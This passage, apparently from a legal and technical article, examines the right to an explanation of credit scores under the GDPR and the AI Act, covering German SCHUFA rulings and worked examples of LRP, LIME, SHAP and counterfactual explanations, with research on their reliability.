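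This method shows people how much each item affected their result, which a list of criteria does not, but it can also expose a simple formula. The applicant in the linear example would learn that her score of 53 would have been 68 without the unpaid bill, 59 without the loan applications and 29 without her credit history. Since she knows her own data, she could work out all three weights and the constant. If the effect of one item depends on the others, as it usually does in a neural network, the answers she receives would reveal much less about the formula.

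The Nuremberg appeal court took the opposite view on 24 June 2025, when it announced in *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025) that it intended to dismiss a man's appeal. The judges cited *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* but held that the agency had to disclose only the principle of the calculation, not the formula, which they regarded as a trade secret. In their view, a person mainly needs to know which data the agency holds and takes into account, because he can then find errors in them.

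That reasoning is hard to reconcile with the judgment it relies on. The Court of Justice expressly placed the checking of data under a different part of Article 15 and linked the duty to explain the logic to contesting the decision. The Nuremberg judges also argued that the formula would be useless to the man because he would not know which data the agency had used in it, yet by their own account the agency had told him. The outcome is easier to defend, because the agency had told him more than the word "principle" suggests. It said, for example, that it rated his past payment defaults as an above-average risk and his use of credit as a well below-average one. This amounts to giving him the core criteria with a rough indication of their direction and strength.

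The Munich appeal court was stricter still. In a notice of 23 October 2025, it held that an agency need not disclose the algorithm, the individual data fields or their exact weights (OLG München, 2025). The decision is a weak guide to the current law because the judges referred to the Advocate General's opinion of March 2023 in the earlier SCHUFA case and did not mention *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which was by then eight months old.

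In both appeal cases, the judges also found that the claimants had not shown that a bank's decision depended heavily on the score. Without an automated decision, the agency did not have to explain its logic to them. The LG Bayreuth instead presumed that a bank which pays for a score relies on it, unless the agency proves otherwise. This question of proof may matter more than the dispute over the formula to someone who has no access to the bank's procedures.

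On 19 November 2025, the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden ruled at first instance in the case that had led to the 2023 judgment. As PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reported, the woman had applied for a loan of €5,000 and SCHUFA had given her a score of 85.96 per cent. The bank treated this as a significantly increased to high risk, although SCHUFA had no record of any missed payments. The court held that SCHUFA must explain this particular result. It must rank the factors by influence, starting with the strongest, and explain how changes in her data would have altered the score. It may keep its mathematical formulas and comparison groups secret. The court ordered the data protection commissioner of Hesse to take action against SCHUFA but left the choice of measures to the commissioner, and it allowed an appeal.

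SCHUFA had weakened its own case for secrecy by announcing a new score in April 2025, based on twelve criteria instead of more than 250 possible factors. Consumers would be able to add up the published points themselves. The Wiesbaden judges saw no plausible reason for SCHUFA to refuse a detailed explanation of the old score when it was about to disclose the new one. The announcement is also relevant to the Nuremberg phrase of 2012, because the largest German agency was now promising a score that people could recalculate.

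### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains a separate right to an explanation. Article 86 applies when a company or authority bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role the AI system played and of the main elements of the decision.

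The "main elements" resemble the core criteria, but Article 86 is wider in scope because it does not require the decision to rest solely on automated processing. It can therefore help an applicant whose file a clerk has genuinely examined. It is narrower in that it covers only AI systems, which excludes a points table written by hand, and applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. The duty falls on the user of the system, in this case the bank, which may know little about how an agency's model works.

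Under the act as adopted, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems of this kind to December 2027 at the latest. The proposal left the date of Article 86 unchanged but would delay the provision that determines which systems are high-risk. Where that delay applies, an applicant can hardly rely on Article 86 until that provision takes effect, and the GDPR remains the main basis for demanding an explanation.

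## Drawing reasons from a neural network by approximation

After rejecting the network's initial state and the training data, Hoeren and Niehoff turned to LRP and LIME, two techniques that identify the inputs behind a particular decision. In rejecting the training data, they equated them with the network's inputs. But the training data describe earlier borrowers, whereas the inputs are the applicant's own details, such as her income and debts, and she does need to see those to find a mistake.

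Disclosing the trained network would not help her. In *Information aus der Blackbox*, a doctoral thesis on neural networks and trade secrets, Linhart (2023) points out that the full formula would give away the secret without making the decision understandable to a lay person. Disclosing the formula of a simple score would at least explain something. This is the best argument for using a separate method to draw reasons from a network.

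### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides a network's output among its inputs by working backwards, layer by layer. Bach, Binder and colleagues developed it for image recognition in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015). It produces a heatmap colouring the pixels that counted for or against the network's answer. Hoeren and Niehoff give the example of a photo of a dog in which the heatmap marks the snout.

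The basic rule is

R(i←k) = R(k) · a(i)w(ik) / Σ a(h)w(hk).

Here R(k) is the relevance of neuron k, and a(i)w(ik) is the contribution to k from neuron i in the layer below, calculated as i's value times the weight of the connection. The sum runs over all neurons h that feed into k. Neuron i therefore receives a share of k's relevance equal to its share of k's input. The calculation starts with the output, and the total relevance stays the same in every layer.

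Suppose a tiny network takes two inputs, an applicant's number of unpaid debts and her years in her current job. In this invented example, she has 2 unpaid debts and has been in her job for 1 year. A higher output means a higher risk.

- Hidden neuron A gives the debts a weight of 3 and the job a weight of −2, so its value is 6 − 2 = 4.
- Hidden neuron B gives the debts a weight of 1 and the job a weight of 2, so its value is 2 + 2 = 4.
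- The output neuron gives A a weight of 1 and B a weight of 0.5, so the output is 4 + 2 = 6.

In the backward pass, A receives 4 of the 6 points of relevance and B receives 2. A's 4 points become 6 for the debts and −2 for the job, and B's 2 points become 1 for each. The debts then have a total relevance of 7 and the job −1, which again adds up to 6. The debts raised the risk and the job slightly lowered it.

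An explanation can be wrong even if its numbers add up. One could divide A's 4 points in proportion to the size of the contributions and ignore their signs, which would give 3 to the debts and 1 to the job. The total would still be correct, but the job would appear to have raised A's value when it actually lowered it. Bach and colleagues use a similar example to show that their conservation rule alone does not guarantee a meaningful result. They define LRP as a set of constraints and accept that different algorithms can satisfy them and produce different results.

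Hoeren and Niehoff doubted whether LRP would work for decisions that do not involve images. LRP's rule does not depend on pixels, however, and *What is relevant in a text document?* (2017) had already applied it to text. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* (2019) later applied it to the way people walk. A more practical obstacle is that LRP requires the network's weights and internal values, which a lender may not have if it rents the software.

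### LIME and a refused loan

Hoeren and Niehoff preferred local interpretable model-agnostic explanations (LIME), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed to work with any model. LIME varies the inputs, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. "Local" means that it concentrates on cases similar to the one it has to explain. In their German article, Hoeren and Niehoff mistakenly write that LIME detects the "local" neural activity around a decision, but the method uses no information from inside the network.

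Formally, LIME looks for the explanation

ξ(x) = argmin L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))².

In this formula, x is the applicant, f is the network, and g is a simple model, usually a weighted sum. Each z is a variation of the applicant's data, and π(z) is its weight, which grows as z becomes more similar to x. L therefore measures how far the simple model departs from the network near the applicant's case. Ω(g) penalises complexity, in practice by limiting how many criteria the explanation may contain.

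The article gives the example of a failed credit check based on the criteria "unemployed", "debts" and "SCHUFA entry". Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose risk of default is above 20 per cent, and the network estimates this applicant's risk at 30 per cent. LIME removes the criteria one at a time and in combination, and runs the network each time to get the new risk. In the table, which uses invented numbers, a variation's weight halves with each criterion removed.

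| Unemployed | Debts | SCHUFA entry | Risk according to the network | Weight | Risk according to the simple model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 30% | 1 | 29% |
| no | yes | yes | 28% | 1/2 | 27% |
| yes | no | yes | 15% | 1/2 | 17% |
| yes | yes | no | 12% | 1/2 | 14% |
| no | no | yes | 13% | 1/4 | 15% |
| no | yes | no | 10% | 1/4 | 12% |
| yes | no | no | 6% | 1/4 | 2% |
| no | no | no | 4% | 1/8 | 0% |

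The best-fitting weighted sum assigns 2 percentage points to unemployment, 12 to the debts and 15 to the SCHUFA entry. It may also include a constant, which is zero here. The lender could tell the applicant that the entry and the debts were decisive and that her unemployment hardly mattered. An explanation limited to two criteria would omit unemployment.

These figures are approximate even in this small example. Removing the debts would lower the network's estimate by 15 points rather than 12, and removing the entry would lower it by 18 rather than 15. The figures differ because the network treats the combination of debts and an entry as especially risky, which a simple sum cannot express. The result also depends on the settings. If all eight variations had the same weight, the debts would count for only 10.5 points. A real network may have dozens of inputs, too many for LIME to try every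 combination. LIME therefore draws a random sample and can produce a different explanation when it is run again.

### How reliable the approximation is

Hoeren and Niehoff call LIME's result a "very reliable" approximation. The original LIME paper gives some support for this. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on book and DVD reviews, using two kinds of model that people can read directly and that relied on at most ten words per review. LIME found more than 90 per cent of the words these models had relied on. But the test covered only simple text models, and it did not check whether LIME weighted the words correctly.

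Another experiment by the LIME researchers supports Hoeren and Niehoff's hope that people can recognise irrelevant criteria. The researchers deliberately trained a model to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 of 27 graduate students trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as a possible factor. Afterwards, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The students had training in machine learning, though, and the researchers wanted them to discover the flaw.

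Other computer scientists were more cautious. Linhart recalls that in 2018 the German Informatics Society advised the government's consumer council that methods for explaining large neural networks were not ready for mandatory use.

Recent research supports this caution. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025), the study closest to the article's case, applied LIME to a neural network with data from a bank and data on home equity credit lines. The researchers consider a method highly unstable if its robustness is below 0.50, and LIME's average was below that on both datasets. So was the average for SHAP, a related method that uses a formula from game theory to divide a result among the inputs. The researchers therefore excluded both methods from their main analysis.

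Stability also depends on the model. In *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026), LIME's stability scores on the German Credit dataset ranged from 0.64 to 0.79 across four models built from decision trees, and SHAP generally did better. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) provides evidence in LIME's favour. Replacing exact numbers with ranges, as a lender might do with age or income, changed LIME's attributions by a median of 0.0072 and SHAP's by 0.0199.

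A stable explanation can still be wrong. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) ran LIME on a readable model, so the researchers knew how important each factor really was. LIME's ranking agreed only moderately with the true one (a Kendall correlation of about 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement), and larger samples did not improve the agreement. LIME found about six of the ten strongest factors, according to the reported overlap (a Jaccard index of 0.45), although the researchers say it misidentified about half. They used health data and measured importance for the model as a whole, so the figures are only a rough guide to individual credit refusals.

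Performance also varies between datasets. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026), LIME failed a test of faithfulness to the model in 6 per cent of cases on housing data and 20 per cent on wine data. SHAP failed in 6 and 26 per cent respectively. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) found that LIME's explanations tended to be less faithful when several models agreed on a wrong prediction than when they agreed on a correct one. An applicant wrongly refused a loan may therefore get a less faithful explanation than one rightly refused.

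LIME can give an applicant useful clues, but "very reliable" is too strong, especially for a neural network that assesses credit.

### When lender and applicant have opposed interests

All these studies assume that whoever produces the explanation wants it to be accurate. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) considers cases where this assumption is false. A developer looking for errors benefits from a faithful explanation, but a bank that expects an applicant to challenge its refusal benefits from an explanation she cannot dispute. The bank also has no incentive to choose an explanation that reveals discrimination.

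The bank can choose among many plausible explanations without lying. Bordt and colleagues applied four methods to the same model's prediction about the same person and got clearly different results. SHAP gave great weight to the first of twelve inputs, while DiCE gave the most weight to the ninth. The bank can also get a different explanation by changing LIME's settings or choosing another model that makes nearly the same decisions. In one test, two models agreed on 94 per cent of their predictions, yet their explanations could differ even where the predictions matched.

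They conclude that a complicated model has no single "true" reason for a decision, so a court cannot say which of two plausible explanations is more correct. An examiner who is allowed to query the model should ignore the bank's explanations and test the model directly, for instance by comparing how it treats men and women. This is good advice for a supervisory authority, but it helps an individual applicant less, since she has no access to the model and needs some reason before she can complain to anyone. The argument about true reasons also doesn't apply to every explanation. In the example above, the statement that the network would have calculated a risk of 15 per cent without the debts is either true or false, and an authority can check it with a single query.

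### The article's two safeguards

Hoeren and Niehoff require a state-of-the-art method, but the bank can still choose its explanation, because LIME, SHAP and LRP are all established and can give different answers. Measuring which method is most faithful does not fully solve the problem, because the measures can also disagree, which is the subject of *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026). The safeguard would be stronger if the controller had to fix the method and its settings before the first decision, keep the version of the network it used, and repeat the calculation to see whether the criteria change.

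Their other safeguard, the warning about remaining errors, is honest but too general. If every letter of refusal states that other criteria may have played a role, the applicant cannot tell how good her own explanation is. Hoeren and Niehoff justify the warning partly by saying that automated decisions remain statements of probability, but this confuses two kinds of uncertainty. A 30 per cent risk of default measures uncertainty about whether the applicant will repay, not about how well LIME has identified the network's reasons.

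Ribeiro and colleagues had already suggested a better approach, which was to estimate how faithful each explanation is and show the user that estimate. They also acknowledged that no faithful explanation of this kind may exist if the network behaves very irregularly close to the case in question. A lender could then at least say that the method had failed. However, *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) found that, for two competing methods but not for LIME, a close fit to the model was good evidence that an explanation had picked out the relevant inputs.

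### Counterfactual explanations

In the LIME example, the lender could instead give the applicant a counterfactual explanation by telling her that she would have received the loan without the debts, because her risk would have been 15 per cent. It could equally say that she would have received it without the SCHUFA entry, which would have put her risk at 12 per cent. A job alone would not have got her the loan, since her risk would still have been 28 per cent.

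These statements come directly from the network, so they do not depend on how well a simpler model imitates it. They also help the applicant decide what to do next. If the SCHUFA entry is wrong, she knows that correcting it would have changed the decision.

The difficulty is choosing among the counterfactuals. Using a common type of black-box model, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 for each person in the German Credit dataset. A lender could mention an applicant's debts, which she cannot dispute, and leave out an entry that she could prove wrong. It could also omit a criterion that it should not have used. Requiring the lender to report the smallest change would narrow the choice, but someone would have to decide whether paying off €2,000 of debt is a smaller change than finding a job.

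### Which methods satisfy the GDPR

Linhart examined which of these methods would satisfy Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR without revealing trade secrets. She considers diagrams from LIME and SHAP very suitable, because they show a lay person which factors influenced a decision and by how much, without letting anyone rebuild the network. Heatmaps also protect trade secrets, but they are less useful because decisions about people rarely involve images.

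Linhart thinks decision trees protect secrets even better. A decision tree is a second program that imitates the network with a series of yes-or-no questions. Since the tree describes the system as a whole, the controller can provide it before any decision, as Articles 13 and 14 require. LIME explains only individual decisions, so at that stage it could only provide examples. But she notes that these trees quickly become too large or fail to match the network's predictions well enough.

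In her view, counterfactuals do not in principle satisfy the GDPR because they do not reveal the system's internal logic. She was willing to consider accepting them based on the law's purpose, since they help people understand and contest decisions. Since she completed her work in 2023, the Court of Justice has moved closer to this alternative in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

She takes a favourable view of LIME and SHAP and assumes that their diagrams show each factor's influence very accurately, but the studies of 2025 and 2026 do not support this assumption. The methods protect the secret as well as she says, but they are less certain to disclose the logic that the controller actually applied.

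### Models simple enough to read

A lender can avoid the problem by using a model that needs no second method to explain it, such as a points table or a short decision tree. The explanation then describes the actual calculation. Bordt and colleagues expect such models to be much harder to misrepresent, although they knew of no research testing this where the parties have opposing interests. The model must also be small, because nobody can follow a table with hundreds of entries.

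The usual objection to simple models is that they predict less accurately, so Linhart did not expect them to replace black boxes soon. In credit scoring, the loss of accuracy seems moderate. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) summarises a decade of comparisons in which large collections of decision trees beat logistic regression, a weighted sum converted into a probability, by a "material but not overwhelming" margin. The tree collections also beat neural networks on typical credit data, and the study's own tests confirmed this. A lender that gives up its neural network may therefore lose little accuracy, but the most accurate alternative, a collection of hundreds of trees, is just as hard to understand.

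A score can be secret without being a black box in the technical sense. The SCHUFA score in the Federal Court's 2014 case came from logistic regression, which Linhart describes as comparatively transparent. SCHUFA could have explained it but did not have to. With SCHUFA's new twelve-criteria score, consumers can add up the published points and work out how a change in their data would affect the total, without using LIME or having to trust SCHUFA's choice of counterfactual. But they cannot learn from the points where a particular bank sets its limit or what else it considers, so they may still need an explanation from the bank.
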